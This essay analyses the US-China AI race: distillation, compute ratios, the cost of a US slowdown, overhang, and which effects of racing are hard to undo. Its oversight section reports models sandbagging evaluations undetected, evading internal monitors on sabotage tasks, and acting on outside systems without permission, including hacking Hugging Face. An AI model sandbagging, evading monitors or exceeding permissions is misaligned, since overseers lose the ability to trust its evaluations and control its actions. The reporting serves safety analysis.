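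80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Since 4 is the square root of 16, all these figures fit a simple formula in which each doubling of the compute ratio R adds the same number of months:

lead from compute alone = 3.25 × log₂(R)

The answer depends heavily on R, and analysts disagree about its value. The table applies the formula to several published ratios, assuming an actual gap of 6.5 months.

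| Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Months left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (IFP) | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 (IFP's earlier figure) | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 7 (chips delivered to each country) | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 (one leading laboratory on each side) | 5.9 | none |

IFP estimated the effect of distillation separately, so the agreement in the top row is some evidence for that estimate. In the bottom row, though, compute alone explains almost the whole gap. The AI Futures Project argues that the amount of compute in a single project matters most, which favours the lower ratios because American chips are spread across many companies. Distillation would also explain less if the actual gap were larger. If the gap is nearer nine months, as ChinaTalk's adjustment for unreleased models implies, even the top row leaves only about four months for distillation to explain.

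There is little experimental evidence. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. DeepSeek could see all of the powerful model's reasoning. A large model trained on the outputs of a rival's model that hides its reasoning might gain much less.

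Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told the same newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan also co-wrote the August 2026 IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues 2026), so his statement is not independent confirmation. The report puts the compute ratio at 10 and the current lead at 8 months. Citing a US industry estimate, it adds that countering distillation could extend the lead by about 7 months. The potential lead is therefore about 15 months, longer than the later estimate of 13 even though the report's compute ratio is smaller. A reasonable guess is that distillation closes half the gap, but the true share could be much smaller or larger.

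### How followers catch up

Fast-following is progress that a follower makes cheaply by learning from the leader. Distillation, the channel that American companies complain about most, requires only a model's outputs, not its weights (CNAS 2026). American companies now use more than half their compute for techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A follower can learn the results much more cheaply by imitation.

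Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude over 16 million distillation requests through more than 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's September report counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. Both counts depend on Anthropic's own judgements about who was behind the accounts and why, and Anthropic wants a law against the practice. Message counts are also a poor measure of how much each company benefited. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the original 16 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, which leaves very few for DeepSeek, even though its models were not the worst of the three.

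Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends it as a widely accepted industry technique, and Chinese regulators took a similar position when American officials complained in July. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters found widespread use of American models' output in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. This makes a blanket denial hard to believe, but the documents mostly concern smaller models for industry, so they do not show how much China's best models depend on distillation.

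Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee, thinks distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House, but a Chinese outlet paraphrased Zhang as warning that a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap and still struggle to pull ahead.

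Open weights give a follower the whole model instead of a sample of its answers. Most American frontier models are closed, so open weights mainly spread Chinese work, including to American companies. They also extend the effects of distillation, because a laboratory that never queried Claude can build on an open model whose developer did.

Published research helps leaders as well as followers. DeepSeek invented an efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another), and American laboratories are free to use it. Even a laboratory that publishes no details of a breakthrough shows others that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile and gives OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example of a breakthrough that others quickly replicated. The Oppenheimer panel had worried about the same effect before the first hydrogen bomb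 test. Followers can also save money by waiting, because the newest training data and practice tasks often sell for far less a few months later.

Researchers who change employers take methods with them. Qian mentions prominent returnees from the United States, including the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. She thinks the effect is small because Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for experiments. Researchers can also spread methods through gossip without changing jobs, but nobody has measured how much this contributes.

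Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way for capabilities to spread, because it could eliminate the lead in a day. The thief would still lack the chips and skills to build the next model, so the lead could open up again. In the best-known criminal case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres rather than model weights.

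### Publishing weights and holding a model back

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, an early language model. About a week later somebody posted its weights publicly. Meta demanded that websites remove them, but people kept sharing copies. The leak matters little today because far better models are free.

The harm a publication does therefore depends on what would have become available anyway. If open models trail closed ones by four to six months, a developer that publishes a frontier model gives everyone its abilities four to six months early. Racing has a similar effect even if the leader publishes nothing, because followers can copy each advance, and their versions usually have open weights. This supports the argument that racing is hard to undo, since a laboratory that stops advancing cannot withdraw the open models its earlier work made possible.

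Fist and colleagues expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed the US government. That left about four months to fix vulnerable software. If such a model's weights were public, anyone who could pay for the compute would have permanent access to its abilities, though each repaired flaw would make those abilities less useful. Fist and colleagues think fixing vulnerabilities in advance is much harder in biology.

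A developer that withholds a model loses some revenue until release, and rivals learn less. Most American developers take a middle course and sell access while keeping the weights private. But they cannot recall answers that a rival has already collected, so selling access is partly irreversible too.

Anthropic said that its new defences had reduced the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 percent and might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. It expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical ability from copying better than its programming ability, because a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the files it edits and the tests it runs.

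Holding models back delays the spread of a dangerous capability only briefly. With a six-month gap, China would have it about six months after the United States, or somewhat later if its laboratories had relied on copying. The delay is useful only if someone uses it for safety research or better defences. Secrecy also makes cheating more attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, because rivals take longer to see new models.

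### Whether a lost lead can be regained

The United States has led China on Epoch's index since 2023, so there is no direct evidence about how it would recover from falling behind. AI companies, however, have recovered quickly. OpenAI's o3 had the top score in April 2025. In July xAI's Grok 4 passed it by less than a point, in August OpenAI regained first place with GPT-5, and in November Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them all. Meta recovered from much further behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 14 points below o3 in April 2025, but by September 2026 a Meta model ranked above Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index.

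These companies kept developing at full speed while they were behind, and Meta could afford to buy chips and hire researchers. Their recoveries are good evidence that a few months' lead does not decide the contest by itself, but weaker evidence that a country could recover after slowing down deliberately. Still, if China took the lead, the United States would become the follower and could distil Chinese models in turn. It would also have more chips, which a follower needs to move ahead. China could limit the copying by keeping its best models secret.

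Chinese developers did not expect to overtake the leading American companies soon. The newsletter TheWhiteBox reports that in January 2026 Zhipu's founder said the gap might be widening, and the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of overtaking them at 20 percent or less.

In the base example, waiting is better than racing if the chance of permanently losing the lead is below about 0.30. That chance is probably well below the chance of losing the lead at all, judging only by the recoveries of 2025 and 2026. The main reason to estimate it to be higher is that AI may speed up AI research. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from such a lead, and its claim assumes tighter limits on chips and distillation as well as faster research.

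When research compounds, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in months does not. Suppose research speeds up in the same way on both sides as their models improve. A follower six months behind then reaches every stage six months after the leader, but the difference in what they can do on any given day grows. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, six months of progress added about 8.5 points on Epoch's index. At four times that pace, six months would add 34 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. An advantage that large might let the leader do something permanent before the follower caught up, even if the follower would otherwise have overtaken it later.

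Acceleration at the frontier would be better evidence of compounding than a longer lead. Fist and colleagues found conflicting signs of acceleration in August 2026. Anthropic's Mythos models were on a steeper trend in the company's own benchmarks, while Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration. Epoch's evidence is more independent but relies on released models, so it could miss an acceleration for months if laboratories used their best models internally first.

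## Projections of what a US slowdown would cost

Amodei would limit pacing to the length of the American lead, which most measurements put at six to nine months. Two analyses written after his September essay conclude that the United States could slow its AI research for a while and stay ahead of China. Avi Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, bases this conclusion on America's stock of chips, while ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too.

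### What the chips are worth

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean slowing AI research while companies continue to deploy AI. He assumes this would make AI safer and examines only its effect on American national security. He considers that effect acceptable because a cap on research compute would leave the US with its stock of chips, which he thinks gives it a lead of several years.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed. The American laboratory could match the Chinese one's research speed with at most 29 percent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have at least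 43 percent of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

Laboratories also need compute to run finished models. Parrack expects the United States to run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models are equally good, enough for several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. ChinaTalk's earlier *Chinese AI Will Match America's* made a similar case, describing AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on a country's compute.

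Parrack's upper figure, that American laboratories would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China, assumes that the whole American industry spends no more compute on research than China does. If China has 1 unit of compute and American laboratories have 9, and each side spends 0.5 on research, China has 0.5 left and the American laboratories have 8.5. If four American laboratories each spent as much on research as all of China, they would have 7 left, and the ratio would be 14.

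But numbers may not make up for quality. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects that most of the economy can manage with AI well below the best, but says second best may not work in cybersecurity and military espionage. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China's lead is big enough for it to break into American bank accounts, while its better AI stops the United States from hacking it in return. Parrack's argument is therefore much stronger for a slowdown that leaves the two countries roughly level than for one that leaves China well ahead.

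Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Those delays show that haste can lose time, but not that a slower laboratory would have avoided them. He is more convincing about theft. Laboratories aren't on course to secure their model weights against a foreign state, and a slowdown would give them time to do so, if they used it for that.

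### A follower that slows down too

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, instead of six to seven, if it could not follow closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else, and suspects that all the channels of drafting together save China slightly more than the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation.

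In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States limits research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the country would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute loses a smaller share of its progress. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory with half the compute runs at 71 percent of the speed and loses about 3.5 months of progress over a year. Slowing to half speed would mean giving up three-quarters of the compute.

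In the second scenario, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer. If drafting, or learning from released American models, is worth about six months and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese laboratories lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or widen. But customers can compare only the models they can use, so if Chinese laboratories at first kept their speed, a model 6.5 months behind would soon be only two weeks behind the best American model on sale.

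ChinaTalk concedes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like and that estimates of drafting vary a good deal, but still concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands says that a country considering a slowdown also needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Such restraint looks unlikely for now. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A cautious projection should therefore assume that China would slow down only because it had less to copy.

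Ordinary safety rules would have a much smaller effect than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

### An example with one unknown

Suppose the American lead is 6.5 months and the United States runs at half speed for 12 months. It makes six months of progress and falls six months behind its own earlier schedule. Let *a* be the share of China's progress that is independent of the United States. That share continues at full speed, while the rest slows to half speed along with American research. China's speed is then

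*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*a*

The difference between the two countries' speeds is 0.5*a*, so over 12 months the lead shrinks by 6*a* months.

| Independent share of Chinese progress (*a*) | Lead after 12 months at half speed | Time until the lead is gone at half speed | Time until the lead is gone after a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 months | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.75 | 2 months | 17 months | 9 months |
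| 0.5 | 3.5 months | 26 months | 13 months |
| 0.25 | 5 months | 52 months | 26 months |

Nobody has measured *a*. The distillation estimate, which suggests that distillation closes half the gap, is of little help because it describes how far behind China is, not how fast it would move alone. China would be 6.5 months behind in either of two cases. Distillation may once have given Chinese laboratories 6.5 months of progress, and their own research may have kept pace ever since, in which case *a* is 1. Or they may need new American outputs every month to keep up, in which case *a* is much lower.

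As a rough guess from Parrack's figures, if American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research and China keeps up only by copying, China's own research provides about 53 percent of its progress. This estimate depends on an assumption about how research speed varies with compute, and it doesn't account for the fact that a follower's own research may be easier because the leader has shown which ideas work.

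Better defences against distillation would raise *a*. If Chinese laboratories could no longer copy new American models, an American slowdown would not slow them down. Each month of delay would then shorten the American lead by a full month, though the starting lead might be much larger. With a starting lead of 13 months, a year at half speed would still leave seven months, twice what remains in the table when *a* is 0.5. Counting on both the larger lead and a rival that slows down would be a mistake.

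### Copying a leader that has stopped

The example treats *a* as fixed, but a follower can keep copying existing models after the leader stops making better ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower whose monthly progress equals its own research plus about 11 percent of the remaining gap. Copying therefore slows as the gap closes, while the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute.

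In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The simple formula gives 12 months if *a* is 0.5. Setting *a* to 0.19, the share of progress that initially doesn't come from copying, would give 32 months. Gan derived the 81 percent, rather than measuring it, by fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival would need about a year to catch a halted leader.

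In the model, a slowdown can hurt the leader even if it stays ahead. The follower's compute keeps growing, so it can close a lead of the same size in less time later. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower will eventually overtake it, unless the leader reaches the end of the process first.

A slowdown by one country can also make the world less safe. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does. A rule that delays the use of new models in AI research has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as productively as the leader. The result concerns the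 timing of a slowdown as much as its length, since rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay over the whole period.

### Overhang

Overhang is a stock of chips and ideas that builds up while laboratories hold back, so that progress jumps when they resume. *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden jumps, because they would leave people much less time to see what the AI is doing, improve it and intervene. On this view, a pause could make AI more dangerous even if no rival took advantage of it.

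AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, laboratories catch up to where they would have been without it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, and everything arrives later by the length of the pause. Under the first model, a leading laboratory that pauses regains its position, but the pause causes little lasting delay. Under the second, the delay lasts, but the laboratory's lead shrinks. A critic therefore can't easily argue both that a pause is useless because progress will catch up and that it permanently gives up the lead. Both could be true, however, if a rival did something irreversible while it was ahead.

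*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a result between the two. Its equations assume that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whether or not it does research. Without a pause, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. If it pauses for a year first, it resumes with four times as much compute, and its research is twice as fast at any given level of capability. It then needs about 11 months, so the 12-month pause delays the final system by about five months.

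So overhang makes restraint less of a setback, because the laboratory makes up more than half of the lost time. It also weakens the claim that restraint gives researchers more time. The laboratory gets a full year to study today's models, but the second half of the climb, which is the most dangerous part in Gan's scenario, shrinks from about 2.9 months to 2.1. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

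Gan points out that the laboratory doesn't have to use all its extra compute for speed. After a year's pause, it could follow its original 18-month schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This would preserve the full year's delay, but the laboratory would have to hold back for another 18 months after the pause officially ended, perhaps with a rival close behind.

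There is little evidence about how large an overhang would be. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a sharp jump is less likely because a pause would hold back several inputs at once, and it cites the recent chip shortage as a sign that laboratories face bottlenecks. A commenter on the piece draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage. If each new generation of chips is four times as good and three generations appear during a three-year pause, the same budget buys 64 times as much computing. The shortage is good evidence that few chips are idle today, but it also suggests that laboratories would make good use of any that piled up, so it doesn't rule out a later jump.

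Ideas probably accumulate more slowly than chips, since researchers need compute to test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to growth in both training compute and experimental compute. A cap on research compute would therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models. A pause on only the largest training runs would leave much more room for ideas to accumulate.

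*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for precedents in technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles do on engines and large structures do on steel. AI Impacts doubts that great historical analogues exist and suggests asking instead how much weaker a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. If the 2018 model would have been almost as good as GPT-4, compute matters most and a pause creates a large overhang. If it would have been far worse, laboratories would need time to develop methods before they could make good use of chips built during a pause.

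Overhang would still be a problem if both countries paused. In Gan's model of an agreement, the follower stays six months behind, but growing compute cuts the time it would need to catch up in secret from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. With the costs and payoffs Gan assumes, both governments have reason to keep the agreement only until about month 19, or nearly month 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved.

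### Reasons to expect a higher cost

China might be closer to the United States than its published models suggest. The available evidence suggests the opposite, since ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for models that American companies haven't released. But that adjustment covers commercial laboratories and doesn't rule out a secret Chinese government project. In the example with *a* at 0.5, a hidden Chinese advantage of four months would put the United States slightly behind.

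A change in chip policy could matter more. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which American policymakers have left loopholes in the chip controls open and Chinese companies have caught up with the frontier. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. For now policy is tightening, and Tom's Hardware describes stricter rules on renting chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China could not have kept up without American help. If so, a US slowdown would shrink the American lead far less with strict controls than without them, and a government that slowed its own laboratories while selling advanced chips to China would be reducing its lead in two ways.

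A follower may also stop depending on the leader. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country could lose an AI lead for good because AI research compounds. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by producing more of them. The evidence that AI research already compounds is mixed. Brose's argument is a good reason not to let China get far ahead, but it doesn't show that giving up three months of a six-month lead would have that result.

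American companies would probably lose some money in a slowdown. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) warns that a slower United States would give Chinese laboratories time to improve their models and chips and win users abroad, where some of their models cost 60 to 90 percent less than American equivalents. ChinaTalk also expects American laboratories to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to China. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Furman notes that customers can switch between AI products fairly easily, which makes them easier both to lose and to win back.

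The size of the loss would depend on where the compute went. IFP proposes that, once automated research passes a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move compute and staff to uses such as serving customers and building new applications. That could raise revenue in the short run. Putting the compute into safety research is more expensive. In Gan's scenario, customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years under the plan with the smallest loss that first learns about safety and then repeats the original schedule. If safety research is less productive, they lose 13 percent and get nothing for the first two years. A company that depends on regular sales to pay for its chips might not survive those two years, even though the five-year average looks modest.

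### How large a lead would be enough

Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, and she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks this is partly psychological, because whenever measurements show China is behind, people point to another Chinese strength that might soon make up for it.

Qian considers several of these strengths and finds that they matter little for pacing. Spare electricity is of little use to China without more chips, and a US slowdown wouldn't change that. Chinese is only about 1.1 percent of web content, so Chinese and American labs train largely on the same, mostly Western, text. Skilled researchers are an advantage, but at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. These examples show that anyone who opposes a slowdown because of China's electricity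 or data should explain how that advantage would lead to better models within the year or two that pacing might last. They don't prove that China has no hidden advantage.

Noahpinion gives a reason to want a large lead, which is that China seems likelier to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. But "comfortably" needs a number too, and the worked example can supply one for any particular plan:

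lead needed = lead to keep in reserve + *a* × months of delay

Suppose the United States wants to keep three months of its lead in reserve. A year at half speed delays its research by six months, so it needs a lead of nine months if *a* is 1 and six if *a* is 0.5. Amodei hopes for at least a full extra year of safety research, which would require a lead of 15 months if *a* is 1 and nine if *a* is 0.5. Today's lead of 6.5 months would be enough for that extra year only if *a* were below about 0.3. If *a* is 0.5, today's lead could support the year at half speed but not the full extra year.

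Projections of this kind can refute the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, because even at *a* = 1 a year at half speed leaves the United States slightly ahead. They can also show which assumptions a plan depends on and how wrong those could be before it failed. They are not enough to establish whether the plan would work, because they leave out surprises, policy changes and the Chinese government's response.

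The best way to improve these projections would be to measure *a*. If Chinese progress slowed in the months after American companies restricted distillation, that would suggest this progress depends heavily on new American models. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, so either change could have caused a slowdown.

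## Observed effects of racing that are hard to undo

Advocates of restraint need to show that racing permanently closes off safe paths. The leading laboratories have worked at close to full speed for years, so if they are right, some of the damage should already be visible. AI might speed up its own development until nobody can slow it, or become too opaque for people to oversee. Rivals might lose the ability to check each other's promises. Investors and customers might come to depend on the race, and whoever wins it might entrench their own power or values. Company data support some of these fears, while others rest on argument alone. There is no slower AI industry for comparison, so even a measured effect may come from AI progress itself rather than its pace.

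### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90 percent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any measured area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

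When AI does a large share of the work, research doesn't speed up in the same proportion. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

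METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a higher figure in November after more than two months of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on the company's own index of benchmarks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

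METR's figure is compatible with Anthropic's. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, research without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old speed. AI would then speed up research by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than double.

METR's evidence has weaknesses too. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot verify much of the finding, partly because of competition between companies.

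If AI progress doubled in speed and then held steady, it would still be manageable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress could keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing. A more capable model increases a laboratory's effective research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. They estimate from past data that 1 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, and that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. One extra point must therefore increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent, to produce another.

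Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain gives an estimated increase in working speed of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another, so progress would slow down if the numbers of chips and staff stopped growing.

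Plausible changes to the inputs reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the required increase from 15 percent to about 7 percent. But they think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and if it is really twofold, each point adds only about 4 percent. Recent points may also have added more than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 percent. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. This doesn't rule out self-sustaining feedback next year.

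A laboratory could stop using AI for research at any time, but returning to the old way of working would be hard. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review has already become the bottleneck. Without Claude, the same engineers would have to maintain a lot of code that none of them wrote. That would probably take months of slow work, which a company might accept if its rivals did the same.

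### Oversight that gets harder

Much of today's oversight relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

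OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra can be both better aligned and harder to monitor, but if it is harder to monitor, the drop in flags is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaves in ten tasks and a monitor catches nine, while Astra misbehaves in five and the monitor catches three. Flags fall from nine to three, but undetected cases rise from one to two. OpenAI has other evidence for Astra's better alignment, and it accepts that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

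People also see only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do. Raj reports that in August, around 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those are passed to a human. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that agents also acted on outside systems without permission in 2026, and that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

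Safety work receives a small share of compute. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July, and about 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI carries out. It calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human time than on compute. A laboratory could raise the share quickly.

Tests also become obsolete faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models take only months to master evaluations that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had effectively solved the benchmark 15 months later. This damage is temporary because researchers can write new tests, but they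 have to keep writing them faster than laboratories improve their models.

Competition could make the loss of readable reasoning permanent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times and so can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "others might" go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

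So far this is a prediction. OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research, and it can choose a more readable design for its next model, but its rivals would still know that a more efficient design works. If an opaque design saves a lot of compute, a company that gives it up alone will fall behind. Companies could therefore most easily agree on an industry standard before most of them have built their systems around such a design.

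### Training runs too small to find

Countries that agreed to limit AI would need a way to check who was training what. A simple rule would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The American executive order of 2023 used a similar threshold for reporting, which applied to runs above 10²⁶ operations. But as algorithms improve, a laboratory needs fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit gradually stops covering the models it was meant for.

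If the number of operations needed to train a model falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/g³ in three years. The table uses several estimates of g collected by Cunningham and colleagues, plus an illustrative sixfold rate. It also shows how many H100 chips could finish the run in 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, which is about 32,000 for today's run.

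| Yearly gain (g) | What the rate describes | Operations needed in three years | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Initial training of small models | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 9,500 |
| 2.5 | Initial training at frontier scale | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 |
| 3 | Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 3.5 | All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 750 |
| 6 | Illustration only | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
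| 10 | All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 1.0 × 10²³ | 32 |

Inspectors could probably find 32,000 chips in one place and might find 1,200, but they would have very little chance of finding 150, which fit into about 20 servers. The estimates differ by a factor of about 300 after three years, so nobody can say with confidence how long a limit of this kind would remain useful. This is partly because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training duration for several of their largest systems.

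Better algorithms may help small hidden runs less than the higher rates suggest. Some of the research that Cunningham and colleagues cite finds that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until a lab had enough compute to exploit them, so the smaller the run, the less it would gain from each further improvement. The historical record also suggests a moderate rate. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year.

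These gains are already the hardest effect of racing to undo, because they consist of knowledge. Even if a country stops making discoveries, it can't withdraw the ones that researchers elsewhere have read about. Stopping would still help. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so progress would probably slow if research effort stopped growing.

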